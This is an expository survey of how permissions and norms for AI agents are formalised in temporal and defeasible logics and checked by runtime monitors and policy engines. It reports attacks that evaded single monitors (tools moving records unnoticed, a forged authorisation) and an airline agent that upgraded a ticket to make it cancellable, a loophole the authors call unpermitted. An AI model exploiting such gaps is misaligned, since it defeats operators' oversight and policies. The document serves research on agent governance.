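|---|---|
| Fully compliant | always (court order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
| Compliant after making amends | eventually (¬court order ∧ personal) ∧ always ((¬court order ∧ personal) → eventually destroy) ∧ always (¬court order → ¬medical) |
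| Violating | eventually (¬court order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬eventually destroy))) |

Every run falls into exactly one class, and the disputed run is a violation. Governatori had already conceded that the paper shows only that one formalisation fails, but later argued in the abstract of a talk, without this qualification, that temporal logic is unsuitable for real norms.

Alechina and colleagues are right about what LTL can express. Governatori's better argument is that people must do the legal reasoning themselves, working out which norms apply and when, before they can write formulas that separate lawful runs from unlawful ones. The table contains the conclusion that an excused collection gives no right to medical data, but not the rules that lead to it. If the legislature adds an exception, someone has to work out the conclusions again. Software can do part of this work. Neufeld, Bartocci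 and Ciabattoni give an algorithm that produces LTL specifications from certain systems of norms in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

Duties that follow a breach need particular care. Suppose the maintenance agent must undo any write it makes without permission. It is tempting to put this in one formula:

always (*w* → (permission in force ∨ eventually undo))

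But this makes undoing a write an alternative to having permission. An agent could write without permission every day, undo the changes every night and never break the rule. The company needs the original ban and a separate duty:

always ((*w* ∧ ¬permission in force) → eventually undo)

An unauthorised write then remains a violation even after the agent has undone it.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a standard example of the same distinction. A cottage must have no fence. If it has one, the fence must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence. The rule about the sea is an exception to the ban, but the rule about white fences is a duty that applies once the ban is broken. Reading the white-fence rule as an exception, "there may be a fence if it is white", would make white fences acceptable. Standard deontic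 logic has a different problem with this rule. Having a white fence implies having a fence, so a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban.

The order of a breach and its remedy also matters. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses formulas about whether another formula has permanently failed. In its example, a customer must not both collect a ticket and cancel the booking, and one who does both must return the ticket. The simpler formula can accept a return made before the breach, while the "reactive" version requires the return to come afterwards.

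### Defeasible logic and the event calculus

Defeasible deontic logic keeps rules and exceptions separate and works out the result when they conflict. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example that drivers may not proceed at a red light but may turn right at one if it is safe. The logic has strict rules, which hold without exception, defeasible rules, which hold unless defeated, and "defeaters", which block a conclusion without establishing another. A priority relation determines which rule prevails in a conflict.

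The maintenance agent's policy might look like this:

| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Writing is forbidden |
| 2 | A grant is in force | Blocks the prohibition |
| 3 | A freeze is in force | Writing is forbidden, with priority over rule 2 |
| 4 | A grant is in force and there is an emergency | Blocks the prohibition |

To allow emergency repairs during freezes, the company can add rule 4 without changing the others. In LTL, the author has to change "granted ∧ ¬frozen" to "granted ∧ (¬frozen ∨ emergency)". That is easy with one formula, but in a large rulebook the author must find every formula that the exception affects. A program can compute the defeasible version's conclusions in linear time, so speed is not an obstacle to using it.

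The logic Neufeld uses reasons about the current state. A labelling function supplies facts about that state, so something else has to work out from the history whether a grant is still in force. The event calculus, which Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986, is designed for this. Events start facts, which then hold until another event stops them. A grant starts "granted" and a revocation stops it, while *f* starts "frozen" and *e* stops it. The agent may write when "granted" holds and "frozen" doesn't.

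On the trace *g*, *f*, *e*, *w*, "granted" persists throughout, so the old grant applies again after the freeze. If the company wants freezes to cancel grants, it adds a line stating that *f* ends "granted". An unauthorised write can likewise start the fact "must undo", which lasts until the agent undoes the write. The record therefore lists the permissions, suspensions and duties in force at any step. Past LTL can also express this policy, since "granted" is essentially "¬*r* since *g*", but the event calculus lets other rules refer to "granted" by name. In the usual version of the event calculus, an event takes effect just after it occurs, so a write on the same step as its grant would be unlawful.

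Some systems also attach a penalty to each breach. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) gives each norm an action that activates it, a deadline and a penalty. In its earthquake scenario, the penalty is 5 units for building a shelter too soon after a shock and 10 for continuing to distribute water after detecting poison. The planner weighs these penalties against its goals and may select a plan that violates a norm. This suits conflicts in which every option breaks some rule, but a company might not want its agent to ignore a production freeze whenever the agent's goals outweigh the penalty.

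### Every second write

LTL also has a strict limit on counting. Suppose writes 2, 4, 6 and so on must each come with a fresh approval, and the others need not. No LTL formula expresses this rule, even though it looks simpler than the ones about freezes.

Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved this using sequences in which a proposition is true at every step except one. A formula with *n* "next" operators has the same truth value on every such sequence with more than *n* true steps before the false one. Suppose the agent writes at every step and exactly one write lacks approval. A formula with five "next" operators gives the same result whether that is the seventh write or the eighth, but the rule allows an unapproved seventh write and forbids an unapproved eighth. With more "next" operators, the same failure occurs later in the trace, because "always", "eventually"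 and "until" cannot tell odd positions from even ones.

Suppose every second write needs approval. Requiring approved and unapproved writes to alternate would be too strict, because it would forbid an agent from getting approval for every write. Wolper's fix adds a hidden proposition that alternates between true and false at successive steps, and the formula requires approval whenever the proposition has the right value. Deciding whether formulas in this extended logic can be true takes an enormous amount of computation in general. A monitoring system can avoid that computation by keeping a one-bit counter that flips at each write and recording its value on the trace, so that ordinary LTL can express the rule.

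Wolper's preferred solution adds an operator for each pattern that a simple type of grammar can generate, and deciding whether a formula can be true stays in the same complexity class as for LTL. De Giacomo and colleagues use linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDL*f*), which combines temporal logic with regular expressions. It too can count in twos, and its complexity is the same as that of LTL on finite traces. If "idle" means any number of steps without a write, including none, the rule is

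[idle; *w*; idle; repeat(*w*; idle; *w*; idle)] (¬*w* ∨ *a* ∨ end)

The square brackets match every prefix of the trace that contains an odd number of writes. After each such prefix, if there is a next step and it is a write, it must have an approval. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2022) gets the same expressive power by allowing arithmetic inside formulas.

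The company may not need any of this, because it may only want to prevent two unapproved writes in a row. LTL can express that rule:

always ((*w* ∧ ¬*a*) → next (¬*w* weak-until (*w* ∧ *a*)))

The two rules give different results when the agent gets an approval it didn't need. If writes 2 and 3 have approvals and write 4 doesn't, the counting rule forbids write 4 and the LTL rule allows it. "Every second write needs approval" could mean either rule, and the LTL rule is probably closer to what most managers want.

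### Authority passed along a chain

Suppose a manager authorises a lead agent, which passes its authority to a second agent, which passes it to a third. The third agent may write if an unbroken chain of delegations connects it to the manager. Let deleg(*x*, *y*) mean that *x* has delegated authority to *y* and hasn't revoked it. A first-order formula can cover chains of one or two links:

deleg(*m*, *z*) ∨ ∃*x* (deleg(*m*, *x*) ∧ deleg(*x*, *z*))

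A chain of three links needs another quantifier, and a chain of four needs one more. No single formula built from these predicates covers chains of every length, because a formula with a fixed number of quantifiers cannot always determine whether the ends of a very long chain are connected.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to agents that handle data. The paper's agent plans medical evacuations, and records that identify casualties must stay on certain computer networks. A record is at risk if a series of open channels leads from its current location to a forbidden network. If the agent tries to open a channel that would complete such a path, the monitor can refuse it before any record moves.

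The paper proves that no formula of metric first-order temporal logic detects this risk on networks of every size. Temporal operators don't help, because they relate different moments, and the whole network can exist at a single moment. Kekatos and colleagues point out the proof's limits. A formula can list every possible path if the network is fixed and known, and logics with recursion or similar operators can express reachability.

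The first of these solutions is less useful when the network changes, because a list of paths becomes out of date as soon as the agent opens a new channel. A formula that uses the current connections avoids this, but it still needs a maximum network size set in advance. Delegations raise the same issue because they begin and end during an assignment. The simplest solution is to limit the length of delegation chains. A company that allows at most three links can write one formula that covers every chain. Otherwise, a separate program can search the graph and record "this agent has authority" on the trace, although it must then store the delegations.

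Kekatos and colleagues divide the checks among three monitors. One searches the network and the map, one checks the order and timing of events, and one examines text. Another component combines their verdicts, and the system tests each action on a copy of its world model before allowing it. In one scenario, an aircraft gets a protective medical marking and plans a route across the front line. The agent then amends the cargo manifest, which mentions ammunition only in its free text, and the aircraft crosses the line. Each step is acceptable by itself, but an aircraft with that marking must not carry ammunition across the line.

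In simulations of two military domains and one civil domain, no attack succeeded when all three monitors worked together and the system blocked suspected as well as definite violations. There were no false alarms. A substantial share of attacks succeeded with any one or two of the monitors. The text monitor was only a fixed list of cue words, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would handle disguised wording. In other experiments, three tools could move records without triggering the network check, and a forged authorisation satisfied a rule that required a real one.

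### Rules that change during the assignment

The formulas so far stay the same for all 90 days, but companies amend their policies. Suppose that on day 30 the company shortens grants from seven days to three. Let *c* be the change, and let "once *c*" mean that it has already happened. Leaving out freezes, the amended rule is

always (*w* → ((¬*r* since[0,3) *g*) ∨ (¬once *c* ∧ (¬*r* since[0,7) *g*))))

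This applies the new limit to existing grants. To let them run for their original seven days, the author attaches the condition to the grant:

always (*w* → ((¬*r* since[0,3) *g*) ∨ (¬*r* since[0,7) (*g* ∧ ¬once *c*))))

If a manager issues a grant on day 28 and the agent writes on day 32, the write violates the first formula but not the second. The company's announcement that "grants now last three days" could mean either one.

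A formula can include changes like this only if its author foresees them. Where that is possible, norms that change with circumstances can satisfy all the objectives in cases where no fixed set does, as an example in *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) shows.

If a change was unforeseen, someone has to replace the formula, and the new monitor needs the old history. If it starts on day 30 with an empty trace, it has no record of outstanding grants or of a freeze that began on day 29, so the next grant would let the agent write during the freeze. The company can prevent this by running the new formula over the whole log before putting it into force.

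Another approach is to put dates on the rules themselves. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) gives each norm a time, so a later norm can defeat an earlier one. According to *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee et al., 2026), LegalRuleML, a format for exchanging legal rules, records when each rule applies and which rules it overrides. The language eFLINT, discussed in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, can represent who has the power to change a rule, because it treats norms as things that events can change.

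Retroactive changes are harder. Suppose the company discovers on day 40 that Ana lost her authority to issue grants on day 20, and declares all her later grants void. The agent had relied on one of them to write to the database on day 25. A past formula evaluated at day 25 depends only on events up to that day, so the write still counts as lawful. The company can correct the log and run the formula again, but it should keep both results. The original result shows whether the agent followed the rules as they stood, and the new one shows which writes the company may need to reverse.

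### AgenticRei and production policy engines

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a system that handles several of these problems outside temporal logic. It intercepts each action before execution and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource. A rule engine then permits or prohibits the action without involving the language model, and refuses any action that no rule covers.

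Policies can also contain obligations, dispensations (which waive obligations) and priorities between rules. In one example, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment unless a named treasury authority approves it. The permission to make approved payments takes priority over the ban and carries an obligation to file a report within 15 days. A dispensation waives this obligation for certain customers. AgenticRei registers the obligation before returning the result of the payment and raises an alert if the agent misses the deadline. In preliminary measurements, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, although the prototype only simulates credential checks.

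Joshi and colleagues claim that production policy engines mostly cannot express such policies. They compare AgenticRei with XACML, an access-control standard, Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, and Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine. Their own discussion of related work supports a narrower claim:

| Feature | Existing engines | AgenticRei |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations | XACML can attach them to a decision but doesn't track them; Rego needs a separate rule that checks whether the duty was done | Tracks each duty and its deadline |
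| Conflicts | XACML has general methods for combining rules; in Cedar, a prohibition always beats a permission | Lets authors set a priority between two particular rules |

Other examples have workarounds. A Cedar policy can forbid an export unless the agent has a credential from a particular issuer, which gives the same result as a permission with priority over the ban. As in LTL, the policy writer has to write each exception into the rule it limits. Open Policy Agent can return structured data as well as yes or no, so a Rego policy can return a list of duties for another program to track. The claim is therefore correct about built-in features, but too strong if it means that nobody could write these policies for existing engines. Joshi and colleagues argue from five example policies and don't report trying to write the harder ones in the other languages.

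AgenticRei's log would help with amendments, since it identifies the policy version behind each decision. But it records attribute names, not their values, so an auditor could find the old rules but could not rerun the decision under new ones. Joshi and colleagues also leave open how a junior authority could add rules without overriding a senior authority's.

The system also evaluates each action separately, and its policy store contains rules but not each agent's history. A temporal monitor or another program that keeps the history would have to report with each request whether a grant is still in force.

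## Getting the specification from people

Every formula so far came from an author who already knew which cases to worry about. In practice, a manager may leave something out of the rule, the person who writes the formula may get it wrong, and the reviewer may not notice. In experiments, even people who have studied the logic often make mistakes when writing and reviewing formulas. The manager's omissions are harder to count, since only the manager knows what the rule was supposed to cover.

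### A rule of five words

On day 4 of the assignment, a manager says "no writes during the freeze". The maintenance agent holds a grant from day 2, and the freeze ends on day 6. The manager plans to look over the database after the freeze and then issue a new grant, but doesn't mention this because it seems obvious. The agent treats the freeze as a pause, so it adds the two frozen days to its grant and expects to keep writing until day 11. Meanwhile, an engineer encodes the sentence with the "after-until" template:

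always ((*f* ∧ ¬*e*) → (¬*w* weak-until *e*))

Suppose nobody issues another grant. The table shows whether the agent may write on four days.

| Day | What the manager meant | How the agent acts | What the formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | No | No |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | No | No | Yes |

All three agree on day 5, so a test during the freeze wouldn't distinguish them. If the company also enforces its seven-day rule for grants, the formula's answers for days 10 and 20 change to "no", but the write on day 7 is still allowed. The manager's sentence doesn't cover the day after the freeze, so even a perfect translation wouldn't cover it. Someone has to ask, "The freeze ended yesterday and there is no new grant. May the agent write?"

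### Writing formulas and reading them

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them watched a roboticist make a mistake in a short introduction to LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it.

The study had four rounds. In the first, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote and answered questions, and their wrong answers helped the researchers design the later surveys. Those surveys went to 57 students from the following year, 29 researchers who had used or encountered LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants judged whether a trace satisfied a formula, translated formulas into English, and wrote formulas for English sentences. The table shows the share of wrong answers in the two translation tasks.

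| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was the harder task, and it is the one a company needs. Greenman and colleagues sorted the errors into a catalogue. Several of them would change a permission in ways that a manager would care about:

| Error | Example | Effect on the maintenance agent |
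|---|---|---|
| Leaving out "always" | Writing always (*r* → ¬*w*) instead of always (*r* → always ¬*w*) | A ban meant to be permanent covers only the step of the revocation |
| Reading *until* as *weak until* | Thinking "no write until *g*" holds even if *g* never comes | An agent that never gets a grant and never writes breaks the rule |
| Reading *until* as exclusive | Thinking the left side must become false when the right side becomes true | The reader believes the agent has to write on the step of the grant |
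| Choosing the wrong step | Thinking the right side of → applies to the next step | The reader believes a write on the step of the revocation is lawful |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always", with 64 cases over the last three rounds. About half of the 57 students confused *until* with *weak until*, as did nine of the 11 who thought aloud and two of the researchers.

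A 90-day assignment produces a finite trace, and people make further errors when they write formulas for finite traces. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected more than 3,000 answers in five surveys for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Two classes at a British university got 21 and 25 percent of the formula-writing questions wrong. The 24 people reached through a research symposium on finite-trace logics got 34 percent wrong, although many of them had only 15 minutes. Newcomers in an American embedded systems course got 66 percent wrong after reading a textbook, and 63 percent on a longer and harder survey after a lecture.

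One common error in the sequel was to describe how a trace should end and forget how it begins. Asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on exactly once, 14 people wrote the equivalent of

eventually (*w* ∧ next always ¬*w*)

with the red light in place of *w*. As a rule for the maintenance agent, this would allow a hundred writes, because the last of them is followed by none. Other participants misjudged how long a trace had to be. On a finite trace, "always (*w* → next *v*)" makes a write on the very last step a violation, since there is no next step in which to verify it. A weaker form of "next" excuses the last step.

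Participants couldn't run their formulas through a checking tool, which would have caught some of the errors. But the questions were short and about lights, with no expiry dates, overlapping freezes or multiple managers.

### Checking a formula that someone else wrote

A company could have specialists write the specification and ask managers only to approve it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can do this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. They used signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of MTL whose propositions compare measured quantities, such as a robot's position, with thresholds.

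The 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a rule for the blue team. They had to decide whether the rule was valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed it would win, and if not, whether it allowed a losing plan or no plan at all. Each participant judged 30 cases and got 13.6 right on average, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rules in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

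Unfamiliar symbols don't fully explain this. Accuracy did not differ significantly whether participants saw the formula itself, an indented English version or a decision tree, although they preferred the English. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 most familiar with them were as confident when wrong as when right.

The errors also tended to be dangerous ones. Participants usually recognised a valid rule, but when a rule allowed the blue team to lose, they usually missed it. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A manager reviewing the freeze formula could easily do the same. The manager might picture an agent that stops on day 4 and waits for a new grant, see that the formula allows this, and approve the formula without looking for other behaviour it allows, such as the write on day 7.

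In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve performance with active learning, a standard teaching method. Average accuracy was 65 percent, but participants who got active learning, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than those who got none, so the higher average is weak evidence that the teaching helped.

Judging every possible plan in an unfamiliar game is harder than reviewing a rule about one's own database, so these percentages may not apply in a workplace. But there is little evidence that people can interpret temporal-logic specifications well. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called them interpretable, and none had tested this on people other than its authors.

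Examples may help. Siu and colleagues propose showing people sample runs next to a specification, and asking which of several specifications is valid instead of whether a single one is. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides on misconceptions about LTL, compares two readings of "*x* until *y*". In both, *y* becomes true at some moment, but the second also requires *x* to become false at that moment. A trace in which *x* is still true when *y* becomes true fits only the first reading, so asking whether the trace is acceptable shows which reading a person meant. A manager could choose between the three versions of restoration by answering at most two such questions. If the write in *g*, *f*, *e*, *w* is acceptable, old grants revive after a freeze. If it isn't, the manager's answer about *f*, *g*, *e*, *w* shows whether a grant issued during the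 freeze counts. These questions are called distinguishing queries, as in the title of *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026). They can only separate candidates that a person or program has already listed.

### Translating English automatically

Language models can now write the formulas. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use them to turn company manuals into LTL and constraints on the arguments of tool calls. In the paper's example, a travel manual requires the agent to check the distance before it books a train or a flight. The translation has four steps:

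1. A translator model reads the manual and the list of tools, defines propositions such as "the agent checked the distance from *x* to *y*", and writes formulas with them.
2. An evaluator model invents sample traces and labels each one compliant or non-compliant, according to the manual.
3. An ordinary program runs the formulas on these traces and reports any disagreement. The translator then revises its formula or contests the label.
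4. An orchestrator model settles the disputes that remain by going back to the manual.

The process stops when the formulas and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds. The paper's formula for the distance check uses *weak until*, the operator that many students confused with *until*.

Anand and colleagues point out that agreement is some evidence of a correct translation but doesn't prove it. Both models work from the same manual, so they can misread it or fill a gap in it in the same way. If the manual contains only "no writes during the freeze", it doesn't determine the right label for *g*, *f*, *e*, *w*. When both models label it as though the old grant revives, the program finds no disagreement and the manager never learns that the question exists.

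A translator can also stop and ask. ConformalNL2LTL, a method published in 2025, has a language model build the formula piece by piece and requests help when the model is too uncertain about the next piece. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's guesses into a set of candidates with a known chance of including the right one. In the usual form of the technique, developers take *n* sentences whose correct formulas they know and give each correct formula a score, which is high if the model thought that formula unlikely. To allow an error rate of α, they set the threshold at the score in position

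⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 sentences and an error rate of 5 percent, that is the 95th score. For a new sentence, the program keeps every candidate that scores no higher than the threshold. If one candidate is left, it continues, and if there are several, it asks.

The kept set then contains the correct formula at least 95 percent of the time, if the new sentence comes from the same population as the 99. A threshold calibrated on instructions for robots would not guarantee this for a company's rules about database access. "Correct" also means "matches the reference formula", and the reference formula for the manager's five words would probably be the freeze template. By that standard, the program could be right not to ask about the sentence and still miss what the manager wanted.

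The same caution applies to any accuracy score for translation, because a translator can score well on average and still do badly on the operators that matter most. *ReasonSTL* (2026), which trains a model to translate English into STL with the help of tools, uses a core language based on a time-limited *until*, which refers to the future. Its benchmark also includes the past operator "historically", which means that something has held throughout a past period. Permissions depend mostly on *since*, so a company would want to know a translator's separate score on sentences about revocation and expiry.

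### How Agent-C and Soteria checked their rules

Agent-C and Soteria enforce rules on language-model agents that use tools, and in both cases a language model drafted the rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules use words such as "before" and "after". One rule requires a shop's customer-service agent to identify a customer before opening an order, and to open only that customer's orders.

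Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate such rules from the shop's written policy, to find out whether users could avoid writing them by hand. They then ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, under the generated rules on the ordinary retail tasks. The model complied with the policy in every task and completed 42.11 percent of them, the same as under the hand-written rules. The generated rules tended to add checks that the rules for other tools already covered.

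Matching scores show that the extra checks did no harm on these tasks, but they are weaker evidence that the generator included every rule it should have. An agent under enforcement always complies with the rules in force, so a missing rule would show up only if some task led the agent to break it and the agent was scored against the hand-written rules. The comparison also covers only one model and one set of tasks.

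*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) puts more human work into checking. A language model drafts the rules from the policy and the tool descriptions, and people then inspect every rule. They also go through the policy clause by clause to make sure that at least one formula covers each rule about changing data that a monitor could check from the record of tool calls. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 formulas for an airline, 33 for a shop and 41 for a collection of office and programming tasks. During the audit, He and colleagues corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones, so the model's draft was not safe to use as it stood. Soteria's later score of 100 percent compliance is measured against these 98 formulas, so it doesn't show whether the formulas match the policies.

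A clause's formula can fail to specify when permission lapses. For example, the airline may cancel a reservation only if the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. Soteria's formula requires an earlier check on the same reservation that found no flown flights, but it puts no limit on the age of that check. If the agent checks on Monday, the passenger flies on Tuesday and the agent cancels on Wednesday, the formula still allows the cancellation. This hardly matters in a benchmark conversation, which ends long before the flight, but in a 90-day assignment the check would work like a grant that never expires.

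Software can find another kind of mistake without knowing what the manager wanted. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) splits each rule into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour. A program then checks that each rule can be satisfied and looks for conflicts between rules. It could reveal, for example, that "repair every fault within a day" conflicts with a two-day freeze. It would not flag the freeze formula itself, which is incomplete but consistent.

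### Learning rules from past behaviour

Specification mining avoids the English sentence altogether. A program receives traces labelled as good or bad and searches for a formula, usually a short one, that accepts the good ones and rejects the bad ones. Suppose the maintenance agent's log contains these six:

| Trace | Label |
|---|---|
| *g*, *w* | Good |
| *g*, *w*, *r* | Good |
| *g*, *f*, *e*, *g*, *w* | Good |
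| *w* | Bad |
| *g*, *r*, *w* | Bad |
| *g*, *f*, *w* | Bad |

The formula in which old grants revive after a freeze fits all six, and so does the one in which a freeze cancels them. A third formula fits as well and is shorter than either:

always (*w* → ((¬*r* ∧ ¬*f*) since *g*))

A program designed to favor short formulas would choose this one over the other two. It has no separate clause for freezes, so it allows the write in *f*, *g*, *w*, and nothing in the log rules this out. The log also lacks the trace *g*, *f*, *e*, *w*, which would show whether old grants revive. Careful agents ask for a new grant after a freeze, so the logs of more careful agents contain less evidence about whether old grants revive.

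Expiry is hard to infer for a similar reason. If the log shows a lawful write five days after a grant and an unlawful one after eight, expiry at the start of day six, seven or eight fits equally well. If the log contains only lawful traces, a formula that allows everything also fits.

Better statistics can't make up for cases missing from the data. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) describes a method that generates STL formulas one after another from network performance data and calibrates the procedure with statistical tests. This kind of calibration applies to data like the sample. If a company's first freeze comes in week six, its data from the first five weeks includes no freezes.

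A system can also infer permissions from a user's past approvals. The agent asks before each write until a program has seen enough approvals to predict the user's answer, and then the agent stops asking. This saves the user time and may work well for preferences that stay the same. But an approval records only that the user said yes at one moment, not whether the yes covered one write, a week of writes or the whole assignment.

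Suppose the manager approves writes on days 3 and 7 and refuses one on day 5. The program can't determine whether the approval on day 7 restored an old permission or granted a new one, or whether the refusal was about the freeze or that particular write. Revocations are even harder to infer because they often happen outside the agent's log, such as when the manager tells a colleague that the project is over. Once the program stops requesting approval, it also stops collecting the refusals that would show a change of mind. A cautious design would therefore give each inferred permission an expiry date and request approval again after any freeze.

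### Whose reading becomes the rule

Formalising a rule means answering questions that the English left open, and the answers favour some people over others. If a freeze cancels every permission granted to an agent, customers are safer from a hasty write, but a team that needs a repair waits longer. While the rule stays in English, a manager can weigh these interests case by case. A formula fixes the answer in advance, and it may be chosen by an engineer with no authority to decide between customers and colleagues. Critics of formalisation can fairly object that this turns a dispute about interests into a technical detail.

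In one test of the airline rules without enforcement, for example, a customer asked to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. The benchmark's automatic grader gave full credit, but He and colleagues regard the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit. Yet their formula for eligibility accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup showed to be in business class, no matter when the passenger got the seat, so an agent could satisfy it by upgrading the ticket, looking it up again and then cancelling it. Whether the formula should allow this depends on how much the airline wants to protect its revenue from passengers who find the loophole.

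Defenders of explicit rules can reply that someone makes this choice either way. An agent that works from the English policy also has to interpret it, perhaps differently each time, and may leave no record of its interpretation. A critic can point to exactly where the formula lacks a condition on the upgrade and ask the airline to add it or defend leaving it out.

The reply is right about the record, but it depends on people being able to read the formula. Participants in the capture-the-flag study mostly failed to notice when a rule allowed a bad outcome. A company can make inspection easier by publishing decided cases next to each formula, such as "grant, freeze, end of freeze, write: violation". A repair team that doesn't know the operator *since* could see from this line that it will need a new grant after every freeze, and could object before the rule takes effect.

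## What can be decided while the agent is still running

A monitor has to check the company's formulas against a run that hasn't finished. On day 20, the monitor has a trace of 20 days, but "always (*w* → (¬*r* since *g*))" covers every step the agent will ever take. By then, some rules already have a final answer, others might get one later, and a few never will.

### Violated, satisfied or undecided

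Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart defined three verdicts for an unfinished run. Each verdict depends on the trace's continuations, which are all the infinite traces that begin with the steps taken so far.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Violated | Every continuation breaks the rule |
| Satisfied | Every continuation keeps the rule |
| Undecided | Some continuations keep the rule and others break it |

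"Always no write" is violated once the agent writes, and "eventually *g*" is satisfied once a manager issues a grant. Each is undecided until then. The verdicts "violated" and "satisfied" are permanent because every continuation of tomorrow's trace is also a continuation of today's. Bollig proves that this holds even when the monitor can observe only some of the propositions.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) points out that "undecided" is better understood as a missing answer than as a third truth value. The rule is either true or false of the whole run, but the steps so far don't determine which. A monitor therefore can't work out the verdict on a compound rule from the verdicts on its parts. For example, before the first step, "eventually a backup" and "eventually a step without a backup" are both undecided, but joining them with "or" gives a rule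 that is already satisfied, because the first step will either contain a backup or not. "Eventually a backup or eventually a grant" also has two undecided parts, but it is still undecided. Amjad and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the set of traces that settle each part and then combining the sets. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

### Which properties are monitorable

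Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart define a property as monitorable if, after any finite trace, some finite continuation would lead to a final verdict. The agent may never take that continuation, so the monitor may never reach a verdict. The definition rules out properties with "ugly" traces, after which no continuation could lead to a verdict.

Every safety property is monitorable. If no continuation of any given trace so far breaks the rule, the verdict is already "satisfied". Otherwise, some continuation breaks it. Every violation of a safety property is visible after finitely many steps, so a monitor following that continuation eventually reaches the verdict "violated".

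A co-safety property, such as "eventually *g*", is the opposite of a safety property. Whenever a run satisfies it, finitely many steps are enough to show this. The same argument applies with the two verdicts swapped.

Boolean combinations of monitorable properties are also monitorable. Negating a property swaps "violated" and "satisfied". For "*P* and *Q*", the trace can be extended until *P* has a final verdict. If *P* is violated, so is the combination. If *P* is satisfied, it stays satisfied, and the trace can be extended until *Q* has a final verdict, which is also the verdict for the combination. "*P* or *Q*" is equivalent to "not (not *P* and not *Q*)", so the arguments for "not" and "and" cover it.

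A set of monitorable rules is guaranteed to be monitorable as a whole only if the set is finite. Amjad and colleagues give a counterexample for infinite sets that amounts to requiring at least one backup, at least two, at least three, and so on. Each rule is monitorable by itself, but together they require infinitely many backups, and no finite trace can show whether that will happen.

### Why restoration duties need deadlines

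"No write without a live grant" is a safety property. The *since* operator refers to the past, so later events can't change whether a write was lawful, and the trace up to the first unlawful write is enough to prove a violation. If the run never ends, the monitor never reports that the rule is satisfied, because the agent could always break it later.

The duty to lift every freeze eventually is different:

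always (*f* → eventually *e*)

This rule never gets a verdict. After any trace, someone could satisfy it by ending the current freeze and never starting another, or violate it by starting a freeze and never ending it. The rule is a liveness property, since every finite trace can be extended to satisfy it. Some liveness properties do get verdicts, as "eventually *g*" does when the first grant arrives, but this one combines "always" with "eventually". The duty to verify the database at some point after each write has the same form and also never gets a verdict.

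Adding a time limit changes the answer:

always (*f* → eventually[0,14] *e*)

"Every freeze is lifted within 14 days" is a safety property, because a violation is visible as soon as the 14 days have passed. The table compares the two rules on a run in which the second freeze lasts 20 days.

| Day | Event | "Eventually lifted" | "Lifted within 14 days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | *f* | Undecided | Undecided |
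| 6 | *e* | Undecided | Undecided |
| 30 | *f* | Undecided | Undecided |
| 45 | None | Undecided | Violated |
| 50 | *e* | Undecided | Violated |

No event marks the missed deadline on day 45, so the monitor needs a clock that keeps running while the agent is idle. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) make the same contrast with requests and grants in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*. They also assume that time keeps advancing. Otherwise, infinitely many steps could occur before the deadline, and the monitor would never detect the violation.

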